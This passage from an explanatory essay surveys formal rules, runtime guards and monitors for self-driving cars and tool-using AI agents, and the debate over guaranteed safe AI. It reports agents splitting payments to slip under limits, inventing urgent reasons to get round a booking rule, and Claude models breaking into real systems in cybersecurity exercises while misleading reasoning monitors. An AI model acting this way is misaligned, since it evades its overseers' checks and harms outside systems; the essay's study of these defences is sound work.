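where v_rel is the difference in speed. (The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.) With a difference of 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. One could turn this into an STL formula almost unchanged, but the authorities check it by reviewing documents and testing selected scenarios, which is far short of verification. The UN's broader draft regulation on automated driving relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, together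 with audits, tests and monitoring in service.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a statistical standard. A vehicle must be able to travel "legally", which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A single violation wouldn't by itself show that a vehicle fails this test, as it would if the requirement were an "always" formula. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in use. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

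China has admitted vehicles through a pilot scheme since late 2023. Manufacturers put each model through tests and a safety assessment before it may drive in approved areas.

German law, as written, is stricter. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required autonomous vehicles to obey traffic rules by themselves. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking the law, as when a lorry blocks the lane beside a solid line, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to approve it.

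If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the Act also requires the vehicle to refuse it and bring itself to a safe state. The vehicle therefore has a legal duty to check actions during the drive, though the Act doesn't prescribe a formula or method. In a case like the one in Austin, such a check would help only if the car recognised the danger despite the remote agent's wrong answer.

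## Enforcing written rules on AI agents that use software

Companies also write codes of conduct for AI agents, which are language models with access to software tools such as a shell (for running commands on a computer), a web browser or a payment system. An airline's agent, for instance, may have to follow several pages of rules on cancellations and refunds. As with an end-to-end driving policy, nobody can locate these rules in the network's weights. But an agent's actions are easier to check than a car's, because they arrive one at a time as structured text.

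### Intercepting tool calls

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions, the user's request and a record of everything so far. It then writes a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments, such as pay("Bob", 100). An ordinary program carries out the call and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model ends the task.

A guard can check each call before the program carries it out, much as TransFuser's guard checks a driving command. The calls, with their arguments and results, form the trace. Many predicates need no perception. For example, whether a payment exceeds 500 euros depends only on a number in the call. Others are harder to evaluate, such as whether an email reveals a trade secret.

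Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such guards. Poskitt and Sun also worked on LawBreaker and REDriver. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One example concerns a user who regularly sends money to a son called Bob and might one day know another Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
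end
```

Before any transfer, a short Python function checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the guard pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the task, run a preset action or make the language model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues tested a coding agent on 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and their rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). They report a rate above 90%, which is consistent with these counts if we exclude two categories where the agent's code lacked the bug that the instruction asked for. They inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless, and let those run.

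Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that controls a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would handle other hazards. Each check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, not counting any wait for the user.

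### A payment rule, step by step

Suppose a company's rule is "no payment above 500 euros without prior approval by the account owner". As a temporal formula:

```
G( pay(payee, amount) ∧ amount > 500
   → O approved(payee, amount) )
```

O means "at some earlier point", as in the safe-distance formula, but without a time limit. The predicate approved is true at the moment the owner approves a payment of that amount to that payee. Before each call, the guard adds the proposed call to the trace and evaluates the formula.

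| Step | Call | Above 500? | Earlier approval? | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_invoices() | – | – | permits |
| 2 | pay(Alder, 120) | no | not needed | permits |
| 3 | ask_owner(Birch, 800), answer: yes | – | – | permits |
| 4 | pay(Birch, 800) | yes | yes, at step 3 | permits |
| 5 | pay(Cedar, 650) | yes | no | blocks |

The formula refers only to past events, so the guard reaches a definite verdict on every call, and blocking the fifth call prevents the violation. An agent can always obey this rule by not paying, whereas a car can get into a situation in which no action is safe.

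If the approval predicate were just "the owner has approved something", the approval for Birch would also cover the payment to Cedar. Even a predicate that specifies the payee and amount lets the agent pay Birch 800 euros twice on one approval. Replacing the last part of the formula with P(¬pay(payee, amount) S approved(payee, amount)), where S means "since", prevents this. The agent may then pay only if it has made no such payment since the approval.

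*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies the same principle in a guard for customer-service agents. Each confirmation is valid for one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before a second attempt, even if the first one failed. The guard also takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a sentence like "the owner has approved this transfer" in a malicious document doesn't count as an approval.

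Suppose the agent owes Cedar 600 euros and makes three payments of 200. No payment is above 500, so the formula never requires approval, and the trace satisfies it. Yet 600 euros have left the account without the owner's approval, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. The agent might do this without malice, by trying smaller amounts after the guard blocks a payment of 600.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a similar case. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each of which passes the check on single purchases, but the total is $270. A more accurate check of each purchase would not help, because no single purchase contains the total. In this case the policy states a daily limit. The 500-euro rule doesn't, so someone has to decide whether splitting a payment breaks it. If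 it does, the formula could use a running total that includes the proposed payment:

```
G( pay(payee, amount) ∧ total(payee, 24 hours) > 500
   → O approved(payee, total) )
```

The guard now blocks the third payment, because it would bring the total to 600. Plain LTL can't add up amounts, so either a separate program has to compute the total or the rule needs a richer logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded tool calls with metric first-order temporal logic, which has time bounds and variables for things like payees and amounts.

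The 24-hour period is invented, like the three seconds in the safe-distance rule. The agent could still pay one instalment a day, or send the money through several payees. The new rule also requires approval for three unrelated orders from the same shop.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) instead gives the agent a total budget. A ledger records a limit for each payment, and the payment provider issues an instruction with that limit, such as a single-use virtual card. If the limits in the ledger add up to no more than the budget, the agent cannot exceed it by splitting payments. This works only if the provider rejects any charge above the limit, including fees and repeated attempts.

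An amount can also change after the check. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer that refers customers with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. An agent checks a file that shows $210,000 and sends it for an automatic quote. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but nothing repeats the check.

### Rules about the order of calls

Many company rules require one step before another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. In the paper's system, Agent-C, the rule requires an earlier call that found the customer's account and returned the owner of that order.

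Agent-C uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. When the language model proposes a call that would break a rule, Agent-C makes it generate another. With open models, Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing the call. Most commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

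Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which simulated customers contact an airline or a shop. With GPT-5, which has since been superseded, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed while following the policy from 66.1% to 70.6%. With open models, average compliance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

An action can satisfy the formulas and still violate the policy. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card that already exists in the customer's account. The printed condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking who owns the card. It would therefore allow a refund to somebody else's gift card, although the shop's software might reject it.

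Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a guard for longer procedures. Their example is a manual for business travel, which requires the agent to check the distance before it books anything:

```
¬book(x, y)  W  distance_checked(x, y)
```

W, or "weak until", means that the agent may not book a trip from x to y until it has checked the distance between them. If it never checks, it may never book the trip. The guard tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. Like the shields for cars, MENTOR solves a game in advance to find calls that would make a violation unavoidable.

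The manual also requires the agent to book the trip eventually. A driving shield can't enforce a duty with no deadline, but a software agent ends its task with an explicit "done" call. MENTOR blocks this call until the booking is confirmed, and suggests calls that would help complete the booking. The agent could still make harmless calls indefinitely and never book the trip.

Business class is allowed only when the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available. Anand and colleagues saw agents invent urgent reasons to get around this rule. MENTOR uses a second language model to interpret the task and the tools' outputs, so some of the predicates depend on that model's judgment. In tests across eight domains, small open models with MENTOR complied more often than commercial models without it.

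### Turning policy documents into rules

Writing these rules by hand takes time. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, and these caught 87% of the risky programs. For the household robot, o1 turned a vague ban on pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering plants.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from whole policy documents. GPT-4o extracts individual policies, translates them into LTL rules, splits vague rules into more concrete ones and merges duplicates. ShieldAgent then groups the rules by action, so deleting data and buying a product trigger different checks.

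When an agent proposes an action, language models and other tools determine which predicates are true, and a program evaluates the formulas. The rules have learned weights, so breaking one counts against the action without necessarily blocking it. Chen and colleagues weighted the rules because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms.

On recorded runs, ShieldAgent classified 90% to 92% of cases correctly and found about 90% of the broken rules. Each case took 31 to 34 seconds and about ten queries to GPT-4o. In live tests on six websites, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 23–68% to 51–81% with ShieldAgent, depending on the site.

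NOMOS uses a language model only in advance, to match each sentence of the policy to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the condition should restrict. A program then searches the resulting rules for structural errors. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The program removed those two from the rule.

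Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, 29 had structural errors. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 10 rules remained. Structural checks can't find every mistake. A telecom policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the model turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded runs, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 requests in successful runs.

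The guard was tested on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a small open model as the agent. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to make a change and others require it to refuse.

| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Shop, no guard | Shop, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of these that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
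| Successful runs | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Successful runs with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because a guard judged by its own rules would look nearly perfect. In most violations, the agent had changed something without asking the customer to confirm. The counts assume that every change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the guard fall to 36.8% and 13.6%. Neither difference in the share of successful runs was statistically significant.

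Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 concerned two clauses that the guard could not enforce because NOMOS had produced no rule for them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the same benchmark with 45 rules in the proof language Lean. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. These rules, too, cover only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a method that records which messages, calls and results may depend on one another, so that a rule can take into account where information came from. Yu and colleagues report that this method raised the success rate on six selected τ²-bench tasks from 58% to 98%.

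### Proving the guard's code correct

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies formal proof to the guard. Given a plain-language request, a language model writes a Python function that allows or denies actions, along with the conditions the function must meet. After a round of questions about ambiguities and a round of ordinary tests, the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

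A successful proof shows that the function and the conditions agree. A language model produced both from the same request, so both can contain the same misreading of it. Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check the conditions. When the guard runs, a language model also reads the agent's record and fills in the function's arguments, such as the recipients of an email. If the model misses a recipient, the verified function can allow an email it should deny.

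The researchers attacked agents in several ways, for example by hiding malicious instructions in text the agents read. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none with VeriGuard. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks with it, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. Successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the researchers added the formal proof step, so the proof can't have caused the drop.

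How the guard responds to a violation had a large effect on the number of completed tasks:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Warn the agent and let it make a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Warn the agent and block the call | 0% | 63.3% |

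Whether VeriGuard increases task completion also depends on the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4, agents under attack completed 89.0% of their tasks without a defence and 85.1% with VeriGuard.

### Predicting violations

Some rules become hard to keep before any single call breaks them. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, originally called Pro2Guard, give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The guard works in four steps:

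1. It describes each moment by a few predicates, such as "stove on" and "robot in kitchen".
2. From recorded runs, it counts how often one combination of predicates follows another. In the example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%.
3. From these frequencies, it calculates the probability that the current run will stay safe.
4. If the probability falls below a threshold, it stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's instructions.

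| Guard's response | Unsafe | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest guard prevents most unsafe behaviour, but the robot then finishes only one task in ten. Warnings keep the robot more useful, but it can ignore them. Looking up the risk took less than 50 milliseconds.

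In tests on Apollo, the method raised no false alarms on safe drives with a threshold of 30%, but raised them on 75% of safe drives with a threshold of 50%. The experiments used only 30 recorded runs for each model, although the paper's analysis requires at least 185 for a statistical guarantee on the estimates. The method also assumes that the predicates capture everything relevant about the past.

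### Language models as judges, and the cost to ordinary work

The other main approach has a language model judge each call. *PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a verifier that reads the conversation before each call that would change data. Yu and colleagues' rebuilt version of it lengthened runs by 74% on average, whereas their own guard decides in microseconds. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Shang, Du and colleagues trained a model specifically to judge calls. It cut successful attacks by 40% to 44% compared with putting the policy in the agent's instructions, so more than half of those attacks still succeeded.

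Yu and colleagues also compared their hand-written checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as a judge. The two disagreed on 77 of 159 calls. The recorded facts showed that the judge was wrong in 30 of these cases and the checker in 3. Another 43 depended on how one reads the policy, and one remained unresolved.

Some rules do need a judge. The airline's policy, for instance, tells the agent to list the details of a change before the customer says yes. The checker looks only for the "yes", because Yu and colleagues found no way to check the list mechanically. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) uses ten rules for opening bank accounts, and none needs a judge. Such rule sets probably understate how often real policies need a judge, because researchers tend to pick rules that a program can check.

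Exact rules can also block legitimate work. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues' guard allowed payments only to payees whom the user had named or paid before. It cut the success rate of attacks from 46.5% to zero, but it also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. One task was to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, and the guard could not distinguish that number from an attacker's in a forged document. In other settings, the guard lowered success on ordinary tasks by up to 76 percentage points.

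Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can already enforce simple rules by matching proposed commands against patterns before running them. *ActPlane* (2026) tested this kind of pattern matching on 190 recorded tasks, with a small open model as the agent, and found the outcome correct in 45.3% of them. The figure also reflects errors in translating the rules and whether the agent returned to compliant behaviour after a block, so it isn't a direct measure of either product. A pattern that blocks the delete command "rm" doesn't stop a Python script that deletes the same files. *ActPlane* therefore enforces rules in the operating system, below the level of tool calls.

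## Why guarantees weaken for open-ended agents

Agents for airlines and shops have a short list of tools and a written policy. A coding or research agent may have a shell, a web browser and an email account, and may work on one task for days. Nearly all the conditions that make proofs about driving possible hold less well for such an agent.

| A proof needs | In driving | For an open-ended agent |
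|---|---|---|
| A short list of actions | Steering, throttle and brake | Any text, including programs |
| A model that limits what can happen next | Physics, and limits on how other road users move | Other people's computers, and the people who read the agent's messages |
| Predicates that something can measure | Distance, speed, the colour of a light | Amounts and addresses, but also "harmful" and "authorised" |
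| A written code | Traffic law | The task's instructions, company policies and many general laws |
| A safe fallback | Usually braking to a stop | Stopping, which doesn't undo earlier actions |

### Actions, effects and stopping

The red-light shield compared three actions in each state, but an agent with shell access can choose any program it can write. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same is true of almost any other question about what programs do. So no guard can determine for every script whether it will delete customer records. A guard can instead refuse any script that doesn't come with a proof that it leaves those records alone. Supporters of formal verification favour this solution because it only has to work for programs designed to be provable, but it would also reject a lot of harmless code.

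The effects of an open-ended agent's actions are harder to limit. A car's surroundings can change only so much in the few seconds it needs to stop, but an email can have consequences weeks later. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Suppose an agent drafts a message asking an engineer to restart a server. If the set contains everything the engineer might do after reading the message, it includes wiping the server by mistake, so the guard has to block this message and almost every other. The designer therefore has to exclude some behaviours. Pek and colleagues could use traffic law to decide which behaviours of other drivers to exclude, but there is no similar code for people who receive emails.

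Long tasks make errors in the model more likely to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

An agent that takes one action a minute for 34 hours takes 2,040 actions. With ε at one in 1,000, the bound is only 13%. With ε at one in a million, it is 99.8%, but it's hard to see how anyone could establish such a low error rate for a model that includes people. Dividing the task into shorter runs with separate proofs doesn't help by itself, because the probabilities multiply to the same 13%, but it does help if a check between runs can detect that the model is wrong. Such checks are easier for a car, which can compare its predictions with the road many times a second, than for an agent that may never find out that somebody misunderstood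 its email.

Stopping a software agent can be unsafe, as it can be for a car. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so the car needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe state. Some software actions are easier to stop. Blocking a payment, for example, leaves the money where it was. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers locked out, and stopping can't recall a message that has already been sent. A safe fallback therefore needs preparation, such as backing up the database or delaying messages before they are sent. Some actions, such as publishing a password, have no remedy of this kind.

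### When the rule depends on whether the target is real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and none of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack.

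A reasonable rule for such an exercise would be:

```
G( attacks(target) → simulated(target) ∨ authorised(target) )
```

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company was reachable and shared the fictional target's name.

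A guard that took its facts from the models' reasoning would have set "simulated" to true in the first case and "authorised" to true in the second, so the formula would have permitted both attacks. Stopping Mythos 5 afterwards would not have removed the package from the 15 systems. In another of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems.

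If the network enforced a list of permitted addresses, a program could check whether a connection was authorised. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A list works well when somebody knows in advance which systems the agent needs, so it suits an exercise better than a request to find new suppliers on the web.

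### Predicates that a language model judges

A traffic light has a definite colour, so engineers can measure how often a detector gets it wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree in borderline cases about whether somebody has been harmed. A harm detector's measured error rate therefore depends on who labels the test cases. Traffic law has vague terms too, but engineers can often replace them with conservative numerical limits.

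If a second language model judges whether each action is harmful, a proof about the guard shows only that the agent never carries out an action the judge labels harmful. If the judge misses 1% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 versions of a blocked action has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of getting at least one through. Even an agent that isn't malicious can do this, because it solves ordinary problems by trying again after a failure.

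The errors may also become more frequent. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A judge whose verdicts match people's on ordinary records may misjudge the unusual actions an agent finds while searching for something the judge will accept.

An agent's reasoning can mislead a judge. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on transcripts of the incidents. They caught all but the Mythos 5 attack, which they missed because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw single outputs from the attack without the preceding reasoning, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that a judge should sometimes work without the agent's explanations, although a judge that sees less of the record may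 also miss the message in which somebody gave permission. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

"Deceptive" is harder still, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it's false. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* attributed the attacks to the models' apparent belief that the targets were simulated. In September, the company said it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from what the models wrote.

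Parts of the Mythos 5 transcript were rerun with edits that made the environment look more real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of the network's internal activity gave only weak evidence of a mismatch with its statements. A specification that uses the predicate "believes" needs a much better measurement than this.

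Designers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult predicate, such as deception, by restricting what the agent can do. An agent that can't send messages outside the company can't deceive customers directly, and enforcing that restriction doesn't require a definition of deception. However, the restriction also prevents the agent from answering customers' questions.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

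Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring developers of safety-critical AI to show a quantitative safety guarantee, and call systems that have one "guaranteed safe". The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. Nobody has to understand the AI itself, just as nobody has to understand a driving network to put a shield around it.

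The paper grades specifications, world models and verifiers on separate scales. Specifications range from level 0 (none) to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A plain-language rule that an AI interprets is at level 2. Hand-written formulas for limited properties, like those for German motorways, are at level 3, and a logical formula that uses neural networks for some of its predicates is at level 4. World models range from level 0 to level 5. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect, such as the network that generated camera images for the braking proof, is at level 1. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with a search like LawBreaker's at level 4 and a formal proof at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or higher.

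One of their examples is a self-driving car whose specification is a rulebook, plus a smaller set of core rules for a backup system. Its world model covers the road, the weather, the rest of the car and the behaviour of other people. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and hand over control to the backup system if they don't. Several parts of this design already exist, including the emergency manoeuvres that Pek and Althoff tested in a BMW.

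Much less has been proved about open-ended agents. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, describes a toy case in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool translated the learned algorithm into Python, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as an alternative to modelling the world, because it makes the policy itself readable. They suspect it will often be harder, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

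The guards for software agents contain some of the three parts. VeriGuard has a specification and a proof about its code, but no model of what happens after it permits an action. ProbGuard has a world model, but it covers only a few predicates. In early 2025, a supporter of guaranteed safe AI conceded that the approach had no compelling demonstrations yet, though funded projects were under way.

### Objections and replies

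Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Mars rover *Perseverance*, but the proof covered only errors in the program. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Even a perfect proof would leave the other four-fifths of the risk, from faulty transistors to the landing. Dickson adds that self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash, although such proofs would be worth a great deal of money.

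Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a machine for making DNA will not produce dangerous sequences. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which is much simpler than predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

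Agustin Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a certain probability of harm. Other supporters add that a model can be useful without being exact, provided it includes everything that could happen, as the reachable sets for cars do. For DNA, a machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on a list approved by biologists. The proof then only has to show that the machine follows the list, and the people who write the list make the biological judgments. However, the machine would also refuse harmless sequences that nobody has approved.

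This is a good answer for a DNA machine or a power grid, where engineers can define a safe region and stay well inside it, but it is much less convincing for an agent that writes to people. Supporters have conceded that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, at least about agents that affect the world mainly through what people read.

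Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An auditor can question an assumption only if somebody has written it down. They add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nothing can. That may be true of a strict guarantee, but a developer without a model can still gather useful evidence by testing, as driving companies do.

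They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would be dangerous only in a world predictable enough to model. This may hold for a deliberate takeover, but it doesn't cover the 2026 incidents, in which a model did real damage while describing its surroundings wrongly.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work, and argues that restricting AI to such uses would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to require fewer resources over time, since checking each new system should take little work once the specifications and tools exist.

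### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving properties of even simple software was a heavy burden because it required highly specialised labour, and suggested that AI could do much of that work. Within about two years, AI was doing much of the equivalent work in mathematics.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof took 11 days and runs to about 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people set some priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Two months later, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly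 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

The work of writing a proof is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was. Agents could now try to do for every formula in a traffic code what Rizaldi and colleagues did for safe distance, and do it again whenever the law changes. They could also prove properties of the ordinary software around an AI, such as guards, monitors and the programs that isolate it from a network.

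It also matters less who wrote the proof. Finding a proof can take a program with millions of lines of code, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check it. A guard can therefore accept code from an untrusted agent if it comes with a proof that passes the check.

Formalization can also expose mistakes in the source material. When Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, it found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record. In one of them, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, a published argument had a flaw and the team took another route. Formalizing a whole traffic code with the same care would probably reveal conflicting rules.

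But more work on proofs doesn't help when the statement is false. The traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 verification contest broke their rule in most tasks, so in those tasks nobody could have proved that they obeyed it. The agents that worked on Fermat's theorem also had a published proof to follow. Nobody has a similar argument for why a driving network with billions of weights should obey a rule, and even if it does, the shortest proof may be an enormous calculation.

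The checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. Lean had two ways to compute the same operation on a piece of text, and in an extreme case one returned nothing while the other returned the whole text, a contradiction that can be used to "prove" anything.

The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each logical step. The false proof used an option that also trusts compiled code, and Lean includes this option in its list of the proof's assumptions, which anyone can inspect. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and it passed two independent checkers. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. Trail of Bits found it while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review, so an agent under pressure to produce a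 proof might find another.

An error in the specification is harder to notice. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean. No library contains an agreed definition of "sufficient distance", let alone "harmful". While working on the proof, agents sometimes wrote false intermediate statements, and other agents caught several early. Any they missed would have failed later, because a false statement has no valid proof. But a formula that misstates the law can pass verification, because a policy may really satisfy it.

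Neither theorem required a model of the world. Agents could now write a Lean proof that a test network has no route to the internet, but the proof would apply only to the configuration that engineers had described in Lean. In the four incidents, the real configuration had internet access, although the intended one did not.
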